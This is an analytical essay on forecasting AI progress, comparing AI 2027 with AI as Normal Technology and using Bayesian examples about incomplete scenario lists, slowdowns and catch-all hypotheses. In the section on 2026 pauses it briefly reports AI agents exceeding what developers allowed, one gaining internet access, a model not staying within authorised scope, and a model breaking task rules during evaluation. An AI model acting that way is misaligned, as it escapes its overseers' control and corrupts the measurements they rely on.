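In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In it, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In their original essay, they also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026.

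The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up AI research, the revenue and valuations of AI companies, and the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Its members said in early 2026 that these measures would probably not show by the end of that year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

In late 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

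The two teams expect very similar things before strong AGI. Both think AI will spread gradually through the economy. Both thought AI might outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. They also expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs.

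At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held differences about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In terms of the earlier example with futures A, B and C, the distance between the two views is close to zero on most indicators a planner could read before 2029, so collecting more of those readings won't help tell the two views apart.

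For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because she distrusts benchmarks, not because she expects low scores. She could forecast the same scores as someone who expects a takeoff soon. Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about benchmarks, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

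More realistic tests may help. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, warn that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI will do in practice. In their first experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. This result is better evidence of useful capability than an exam score, but it can't show how many firms will hand such work to an agent.

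### Grading the forecasts for 2025

In early 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that the quantities it had forecast for 2025 were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
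| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Rapid growth | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising through the year | Well behind |

The row for task length has two figures because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was on pace with what the team's model implied, but well behind the line on the graph. The overall figure also depends on how the team combines its results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the team prefers to average by category.

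The research speed-up is the most important row for the causal chain, but its low score is hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* before seeing the trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, and later acknowledged that its starting estimate was too high. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of its members said the 17% score mostly reflected this correction rather than slow growth. The member also said that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading. The team's later estimates of the overall pace have also been higher than 65%.

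*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and placed the takeoff about 21 to 33 months later, between the start and end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that the world is on AI 2027's path and measures only how fast it is moving. The team says it would first check whether events were heading in another direction, but an average can easily hide such a change. If revenue kept growing while AI did little to speed up research, a future with a profitable AI industry and no takeoff could be graded as a slow version of AI 2027.

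Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the same period and wrote mostly about how little people used the best systems. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% used one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. The rival team's reply cites a figure of 76%, but it came from a broader question about clinical decisions, so both figures could be right.

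The same applies to the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI 2027 side answers that hours don't measure importance well, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. Narayanan and Kapoor said that each side seemed to grow more certain of its interpretation as the evidence came in.

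### When two views become a list of two futures

The AI 2027 team says it is known for thinking AI will be fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor are known for thinking it will be slow. The team calls this close to the truth but not quite right. The contrast is ambiguous because "slow" can mean slow progress in capabilities or slow diffusion.

Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak new model was no reason to agree with them. The new readers seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence, reasoning by elimination that if AI wasn't improving as fast as promised, the paper predicting slow effects must be right.

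*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal welfare advocates, says explicitly that "only two futures are plausible". Either AI progress slows, perhaps because people deliberately stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. This list omits a future in which AI becomes very capable but farms, courts and hospitals take decades to adopt it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

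In this example with invented numbers, an observer compares only two futures: a takeoff, with fast capability gains and abrupt diffusion, and a slow future, with modest capability gains and gradual diffusion. She has three test results that show fast progress and one survey that shows gradual diffusion. Each reading has an 80% chance of matching the true state of what it measures, and the readings are independent within each future.

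The table compares her conclusions with those she would reach from a list of all four combinations, starting with equal probabilities in each case.

| Future | Likelihood of the four readings | List of two | List of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability, abrupt diffusion | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 | 94% | 20% |
| Modest capability, gradual diffusion | 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 | 6% | 1% |
| Fast capability, gradual diffusion | 0.8³ × 0.8 = 0.4096 | not listed | 79% |
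| Modest capability, abrupt diffusion | 0.2³ × 0.2 = 0.0016 | not listed | 0.3% |

On the longer list, the probability of abrupt diffusion falls from 94% to about 20%. With the shorter list, she had treated three tests of AI systems as evidence of how quickly offices would adopt AI. She was right about capability, and the probability of that conclusion rises to about 98% on the longer list.

If three surveys instead show abrupt diffusion and one test shows modest progress, the two-scenario list again puts the probability of a takeoff at 94%, but the best explanation is now modest AI that spreads suddenly. That could happen if a large software company added an assistant for routine customer service to a product that most firms already use, and competition forced those firms to turn it on. Many people might lose their jobs in a year when the best AI did not improve. A government that mistook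 this for a takeoff might prepare for superintelligence when it needed to expand unemployment support.

Equal starting probabilities may overstate the chances of the mixed futures, since better AI should usually spread faster. If the observer instead gives each mixed future 10% and each of the others 40%, then after her original readings a takeoff is as likely as fast capability with gradual diffusion, at about 48% each, which is still far from 94%.

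Another problem with using this evidence against AI 2027 is that AI 2027 also predicts gradual diffusion across most of the economy until strong AGI. A survey taken before then should therefore find gradual diffusion about 80% of the time in that future too. With that correction and equal starting probabilities, the two fast-capability futures end up tied at just under 50% each. The survey was useful against the popular version of AI 2027, but it can't test the version described here.

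An observer who wants to tell the two scenarios apart early would do better to look inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The companies are best placed to measure this acceleration, but competition gives them reasons not to share the results.

Narayanan and Kapoor resist a middle ground between the two views, warning that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning is fair when applied to beliefs about causes, because someone who believes that superintelligence will remove every barrier to adoption can't also believe that those barriers will hold for 50 years. But a planner can list four outcomes without accepting four theories, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that one of the mixed outcomes could happen.

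An earlier forecast also supports treating AI's capabilities separately from their effects. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted AI's progress up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

### Is "normal" a catch-all?

A reader of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter asked what would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, could all count as normal. The AI Futures Project similarly complained that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability for transformative AI by any particular date.

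Parts of their guide support the objection. They describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers and as a very weak claim. They say its core is the causal account of how technology affects society, not any specific effect AI might have. If that were the whole thesis, "normal" would resemble the entry "anything other than A" in the earlier example, which only an observation of A could count against.

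Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that their causal account does exclude something, because it implies that better AI won't by itself remove the barriers to using AI. If hospitals, courts and factories reorganised within months of a new model's release simply because the model was so good, that would be strong evidence against the account, even without superintelligence. They have also committed themselves to a timescale of decades, to the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, and to a world in 2027 that looks much like 2025. They think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only within the rival worldview, because in their view people and institutions can still choose between very different futures.

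That reply seems good enough to defend the original essay, but not the weaker restatement. Even with it, "normal" covers too much to be very useful as an entry in a scenario set. Narayanan thinks AI may come to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet did, with small effects on productivity. In another normal future, AI advances quickly but hospitals don't use it for 20 years. A planner should list these two futures separately, since the first involves wide adoption with little gain in productivity and the second involves slow adoption.

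*AI 2027* has the opposite weakness, since it tells one detailed story. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Its precise dates can easily turn out wrong, and someone choosing between the two views could take each wrong date as support for "normal".

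A takeoff in 2033 would miss the dates in AI 2027 and also contradict AI as Normal Technology. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027, take that possibility seriously. In the two teams' joint statement, they gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both teams therefore roughly expect 2029 to look ordinary, so an ordinary 2029 would be very weak evidence for either view.

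## Two apparent slowdowns with unlisted causes

A planner who distrusts adoption surveys can instead track AI capability through test scores, new models and the size of training runs. These indicators can also mislead her, because they may level off for a reason she hasn't listed. In late 2024, many people thought disappointing results from larger training runs meant AI progress was stalling, but it was about to continue by another route. In autumn 2026, AI companies paused some training and withheld a model for safety reasons, which can look much like a stall to outsiders.

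### Five days in November 2024

Until 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the phase in which a model learns the patterns of language from vast amounts of text. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that models improve fairly regularly as developers increase data, computing power and model size. People call these regularities scaling laws, though they are not guaranteed to continue.

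Between 9 and 13 November 2024, three news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were giving smaller gains. The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of "GPT" AI Improvements Slows* (2024), was about Orion, a model OpenAI was preparing as its next flagship. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than its predecessor, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Employees who tried Orion found that it beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. OpenAI had also set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024).

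Two days later, the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view was significant because Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been an early advocate of the method. On 13 November Bloomberg described diminishing returns at three leading companies, in a story that NDTV also carried. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

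Many readers saw only two possible futures in these reports, continued scaling or stalled progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* began by saying that language model development seemed to have hit a ceiling. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that scaling would probably continue, though he admitted that he was relying only on past experience.

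### The route that both answers left out

OpenAI had released a preview of its o1 model in September, two months before the argument began. o1 is a reasoning model, and developers make and use such models roughly like this:

1. They start with an ordinary pretrained model.
2. They train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often in maths or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the training strengthens whatever ways of working led to correct ones.
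3. When someone uses the model, it works through the problem at length before answering. More computation at this stage, known as test-time compute, generally gives better answers.

Developers therefore had two new ways of turning computing power into capability, even if pretraining was giving them less. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, offered a striking comparison from his research on poker. Letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. (Poker is a narrow game, so nobody should expect the same ratio for legal research.)

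Hu and Tong described all this in the same story that quoted Sutskever, and also reported that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were building their own versions. The Decoder mentioned that Altman had already said OpenAI would concentrate on o1 and its successors, in an article whose headline said that scaling had hit a wall. Readers in November 2024 could therefore find the missing causes in the same articles that reported the slowdown, while the students with the pruned car diagram had to recall them from memory.

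The word "scaling" probably caused some of the confusion. People used it both for making pretraining runs larger and for AI progress in general, so bad news about pretraining sounded like bad news about progress. Sutskever himself did not draw that conclusion, and told Reuters that scaling "the right thing" now mattered more than ever.

Doubting the new route was reasonable at the time. Reasoning models are built on pretrained ones, so their gains might have been a one-time jump that ended once developers had got the most from existing models. The method also worked best where a computer could check the answers, which isn't possible for much of what people do at work. A careful observer could have given the route a fairly low prior, but leaving it out altogether was a mistake. Platformer avoided that mistake, warning under its own "scaling wall" headline that the reports were accurate but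 easy to misread, and that there might be more than one path to very capable AI.

### Training compute as a signpost

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and the full version of o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150. Epoch estimates that the best available score grew roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. If that is right, the articles about a wall appeared seven months into a period of unusually fast progress.

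The reports about pretraining were still largely correct. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and reasoning models soon overtook it. OpenAI's later flagship, GPT-5, was a better model, but Epoch estimated that it used less training compute (the total computation that goes into training a model) than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from reasoning training on a smaller model.

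This was awkward for anyone using training compute as a signpost. For years the most capable models had also been the ones trained with the most compute, so a planner could estimate progress from the size of the largest training runs. The table shows roughly what she should have expected to see in late 2024 if she had listed all three futures.

| | Pretraining keeps paying off | Progress stalls | Progress moves to reasoning |
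|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a larger pretraining run | Large | Small | Small |
| Training compute of the next flagship | Higher | Level or lower | Higher or lower |
| Computation each time someone uses a model | Little change | Little change | Much higher |
| Scores on hard maths and coding tests | Rising | Flat | Rising |

The press argued mostly about the evidence in the top row, which fits both a stall and a move to reasoning. A planner who had listed only the first two futures would have taken GPT-5's training compute as further evidence of a stall. She would have seen her mistake from the evidence in the bottom row, and o1's scores were already available.

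Investors had money at stake because demand for AI chips may collapse if progress stalls but can keep growing if progress moves to reasoning. In the second case, more of the demand comes from running models than from training them. Hu and Tong quoted Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who expected a shift from huge pretraining clusters to "inference clouds" spread across many places.

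Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, since developers could scale up reasoning training as well. But training compute has remained hard to use as a signpost. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Training compute could still matter a great deal for the level of capability, but it wouldn't have shown a planner that progress had sped up.

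### The pauses of 2026

In 2024, companies kept trying to make better models and found a new way to do it. In 2026, some deliberately held back for a while after AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had allowed.

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning that month, then stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October, after the company tightened its security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the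 11-day pause also covered the company's internal use of the models.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters attributed this to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Suppose a planner tracks AI progress by the best score of any model OpenAI has released. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, so her indicator would have been flat for 75 days. If her only scenarios were "progress continues" and "progress stalls", those 75 days would count slightly in favour of a stall, even though OpenAI had built another model during that time and chosen not to release it.

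The effect was small in this case. A gap of 11 weeks between flagships is hardly alarming, and Anthropic released a new model in September. The 11-day training pause would have been even harder to detect. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, 11 days of progress is about 0.45 points, close to the 0.4-point difference between Epoch's scores for o1 in two editions of its data.

However, longer pauses are a real possibility. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. If several companies held back their best models for a year, every indicator based on public releases would flatten.

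None of the slowdowns in the UK government's 2026 scenarios comes from deliberate restraint. An official who mistook restraint for a technical limit might put off preparing for dangerous systems just when companies were withholding models because of the danger. Planners should therefore list restraint separately from a technical slowdown.

### Telling restraint from a technical limit

The most useful evidence is how well the unreleased models perform. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw results for unreleased models, including three that had finished training between July and October. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. A document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher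 because it included newer, unreleased models.

The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is well inside the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But the extra models may matter more for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one sudden jump in 2026 and that the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

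OpenAI's figures also suggest that restraint and rapid progress can coincide. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's AI agents completed research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Both training pauses fell within those seven months, so a planner who took them as a sign that AI methods had stopped yielding gains would have been wrong.

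Outsiders can't easily check this kind of evidence. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) questioned whether METR can hold Anthropic to account when it depends on the company for access.

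A company's own explanation is weaker evidence still, because safety is a flattering reason to give for withholding a disappointing model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner thinks companies withhold three disappointing models for every dangerous one, and that they cite safety for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the disappointing ones. When a company cites safety, the odds of disappointment to danger move from 3:1 to (3 × 0.3):(1 × 0.9), which is even. The announcement raises her probability that the model is dangerous from 25% to only 50%.

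She should give more weight to actions that would make little sense as a cover story. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and disclosed a flaw in widely used software that it had found while testing its defences. A company embarrassed by a weak model has easier ways to explain a delay. There is less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and the model could have been both unsafe and disappointing.

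If a company was holding back a strong model, its next release should be a clear improvement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This counts against a stall, though OpenAI supplied the figures.

Sometimes capability stops rising because companies have stopped training altogether, and nobody has a stronger model in reserve. Even a complete set of internal scores would then be flat. To distinguish this pause from a technical limit, a planner would have to check whether computing power is idle or has moved to safety work, and how quickly scores rise when training resumes. Companies at a technical limit would still be paying for large training runs but getting little improvement from them.

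The cause of an apparent slowdown can remain unclear long afterward. When Claude 3.5 Opus was delayed in 2024, Anthropic removed mentions of it from its website. Willison (2024) reproduces a Bloomberg passage in which a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models. Anthropic never released a model under that name, and a planner who counted releases couldn't have known whether the model was weak, expensive or set aside for other plans.

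### A test without room at the top

An indicator can also flatten because the test is too easy. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives a system many tasks of known length, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

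This works well if the system fails at a reasonable number of the longer tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. By then the best systems were solving so many of the tasks that the 50% point depended heavily on a few long ones and on the shape of the curve.

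A simplified example shows why. Suppose the chance of completing a task is h ÷ (h + t), where h is the system's time horizon and t is the length of the task. On eight-hour tasks, the system's success rate changes like this as its horizon keeps doubling:

| Time horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | |
| 16 hours | 67% | 17 points |
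| 32 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 64 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 128 hours | 94% | 5 points |

Measured by the success rate, progress would appear to slow, even though the horizon had doubled every time. With 31 such tasks, the last doubling would add fewer than two successes, so a couple of faulty tasks could hide it.

METR reports the horizon instead of the success rate, so its results near the limit become erratic or stop appearing, and may not level off. In a March 2026 note, METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the task's rules. METR also leaves some models out because it lacks the capacity to test them all, so a planner can't infer from a gap in the chart that progress has paused.

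A harder test solves this, but it takes time to build and has to include some older models so that people can compare the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update for METR, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average across all these tasks would have hidden the difference.

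The table compares four explanations for a flat indicator. In the last column, capability is still rising.

| | Technical limit | Companies withhold models | Companies pause training | Test is too easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models on the existing test | Flat | Flat | Flat if the pause is long | Flat or erratic |
| Unreleased models on a harder test | Flat | Rising | Flat until training resumes | Rising |
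| Public models on a harder test | Flat | Flat | Flat if the pause is long | Rising |
| Large training runs | Continue, with small gains | Continue | Stop | Continue |

A test at its ceiling is evidence of neither a stall nor rapid hidden progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters who extended the old trend past the point where measurement stopped greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's data partly support him. In October 2026 its agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, five months after METR's measure had passed its reliable limit of 16 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, and METR has long said that its own are tidier than most real work. A planner who filled the gap in METR's chart with the old trend could therefore be as wrong about capability at work as one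 who read the gap as a stall.

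## Giving "none of the above" a probability

A planner who suspects that her list of scenarios is incomplete could add "none of these" and give it a probability. People tend to set that probability too low, as the students with the pruned car diagram did. Even if she avoids that mistake, statisticians have disagreed about whether the method can work at all. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* reprints part of a discussion, published in 1962, in which they did so.

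George Barnard, a British statistician, argued that the probabilities of a list of hypotheses add up to one only if the list covers every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of "something else" was poorly defined, but thought it was usually very small.

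Savage gave the example of asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. The possible answers are a list of temperatures, which leaves out the possibility that californium has no definite melting point because it turns straight into gas or behaves like glass. Bayes' rule can still give a sensible answer if we assume there is a melting point. Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else".

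Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called this a red herring. In his view a posterior only divides probability among the hypotheses that people have suggested. He could reserve some probability, ε, for the others, and bring in a brilliant new hypothesis if somebody thought of one. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and added: "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." (Mathematicians usually use ε for something tiny.)

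Lindley was right that B has a probability of 88% if either A or B is true. But a planner about to move money usually wants to know B's probability without that condition. Another participant, E. S. Pearson, suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

### Why a small catch-all can still matter

Savage's defence depends on "something else" being improbable. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that low probability alone isn't enough to justify ignoring it.

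They imagine an urn holding a million billion balls, and 26 theories about how someone filled it. Under Theory A, every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. Under Theory B, every ball is marked B except one Z. The pattern continues through Theory Y, but under Theory Z, every ball is marked Z. A series of coin tosses decides which theory is true, so A has a prior of about 50%, B about 25%, and Z about 1.5 in 100 million.

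Someone now draws a ball marked Z. If she had left out the last few theories as too unlikely, her probability for A would stay at 50%, because the theories she kept all explain the draw equally badly. With Theory Z included, her probability for A drops to nearly zero.

According to Fitelson and Thomason, it is safe to ignore very improbable or unknown theories only if either nothing unknown could explain the evidence or at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely. A planner can rarely be sure of the first condition, so she has to rely on the second.

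In the example with futures A, B and C, suppose she gives C a prior of one in a million and splits the rest equally between A and B. Her four readings (low uptake three times and rising capability once) favour C over B by 9 to 1. If she got the same four readings every quarter, C would overtake B after six rounds, or a year and a half.

### What does "none of these" predict?

The planner can choose a prior for the catch-all, even if it is only a rough guess. The real difficulty, as with the label "anything other than A", is the likelihood, which is a weighted average over all the futures she hasn't thought of:

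P(data | none of these) = w₁ × P(data | F₁) + w₂ × P(data | F₂) + …

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the missing futures, and each weight w is that future's share of the catch-all's probability. She doesn't know the futures or the weights, so she can be certain only that the result is between 0 and 1.

The table shows how much this matters if she gives A and B priors of 0.4 each and the catch-all 0.2.

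| Catch-all's likelihood for the four readings | A | B | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 81% | 8% |
| 0.0625 | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| 0.23 | 4% | 29% | 66% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

B's probability could be anywhere from about 9% to 88%. The bottom row is extreme because it requires a future in which these exact readings were certain to occur. Michael Lew gives a similar example in a comment on the post about Barnard, in which all ten tosses of a coin were preordained. Few people would put much weight on such a story, but ruling it out barely narrows B's range. If indicators are noisy enough that no future makes any single reading more than 90% likely, the catch-all's likelihood is at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the bottom of the range rises only to 13%.

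Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. Future A has at most a 12% chance, whatever the catch-all predicts, so the planner can stop treating A as the likely outcome. B's probability stays below 90%, so a department that would cut a programme only if it were 90% sure of a slowdown should keep it. But the planner can't say whether B is more likely than not, which is probably what her minister will ask.

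More data would widen the range. After a second identical round, B's probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 98%, because the likelihoods of A and B shrink with every round while the catch-all's likelihood could still be anything from 0 to 1.

The middle row treats every reading under the catch-all as a coin toss, which gives the four readings a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, slightly higher than B's 0.0512. This number depends on how she divided up the readings, so the even split is less neutral than it looks. If she had recorded uptake as low, medium or high, an even split would have given a different number.

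### Knowing something about the unknown

The catch-all has no definite likelihood, so many philosophers have concluded that it is unusable. Chloé de Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*.

De Canson imagines someone with a wrapped book who has thought of only two possibilities, a novel and a collection of poems. She may have good reason to think it is something else, even if she can't say what, if the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. If a physicist names two rival theories to someone with no training in physics, that person will find "neither" no harder to assess than either theory.

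This seems right, and the planner can use it. She may believe that missing futures are usually mixtures of listed ones. A and B each pair a capability path with an uptake path, so there are two ways to mix them: rising capability with low uptake, or flat capability with high uptake. If she splits the catch-all's probability equally between these mixtures, the catch-all's likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4608 + 0.5 × 0.0008, or about 0.23. The fourth row of the table uses this likelihood, which lowers B's probability to 29%.

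By then she has more or less thought of C. De Canson calls coming to consider a possibility one was unaware of "awareness growth", and argues that it consists in drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that already existed. On this view, whether C looks like a new possibility or part of an old one depends mostly on how she worded her list. For example, capable AI with low adoption is a new entry to a reader of the UK government's 2026 scenarios, but one half of "progress continues" to a reader of the OECD's four classes.

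### Carving a new future out of the catch-all

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that people calculate probabilities for the hypotheses they take seriously and keep a catch-all for the rest, without giving it a probability. Shimony wrote, in a passage de Canson quotes, that each investigation sets up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" in which the rules of probability apply.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) develops this into "open-minded Bayesianism". The paper defines each hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible data. The catch-all is then the set of all probability assignments that don't belong to any listed hypothesis, so it gives many probabilities for the data instead of one.

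Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding a new hypothesis. When someone thinks of one, she separates it from the catch-all, gives it part of the catch-all's prior, and works out how well it predicted the evidence she already has. The ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which makes "careless" more than three million times as probable as "careful" if she started with no preference. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives was only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contamination would make five positives certain, so if all three explanations started out equally probable, contaminated strips are now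 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

The planner can do the same with C. If she gives C 0.15 of the catch-all's 0.2, she leaves 0.05 for whatever else she has missed. B is still 7.1 times as probable as A. Even if the likelihood of the remaining catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1, B's probability is now between 14% and 22%, compared with 9% to 88% before. C's is between 49% and 75%.

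So the planner learns much more by naming one good candidate future than by refining the catch-all's probability. How much more depends on how much of that probability she assigns to the new future. If she had given C only 0.05 and left 0.15 in the catch-all, B's range would be 10% to 44%.

### Futures made to fit the data

A planner can abuse this method by writing a future that perfectly explains readings they have already seen, then counting those readings as evidence for it.

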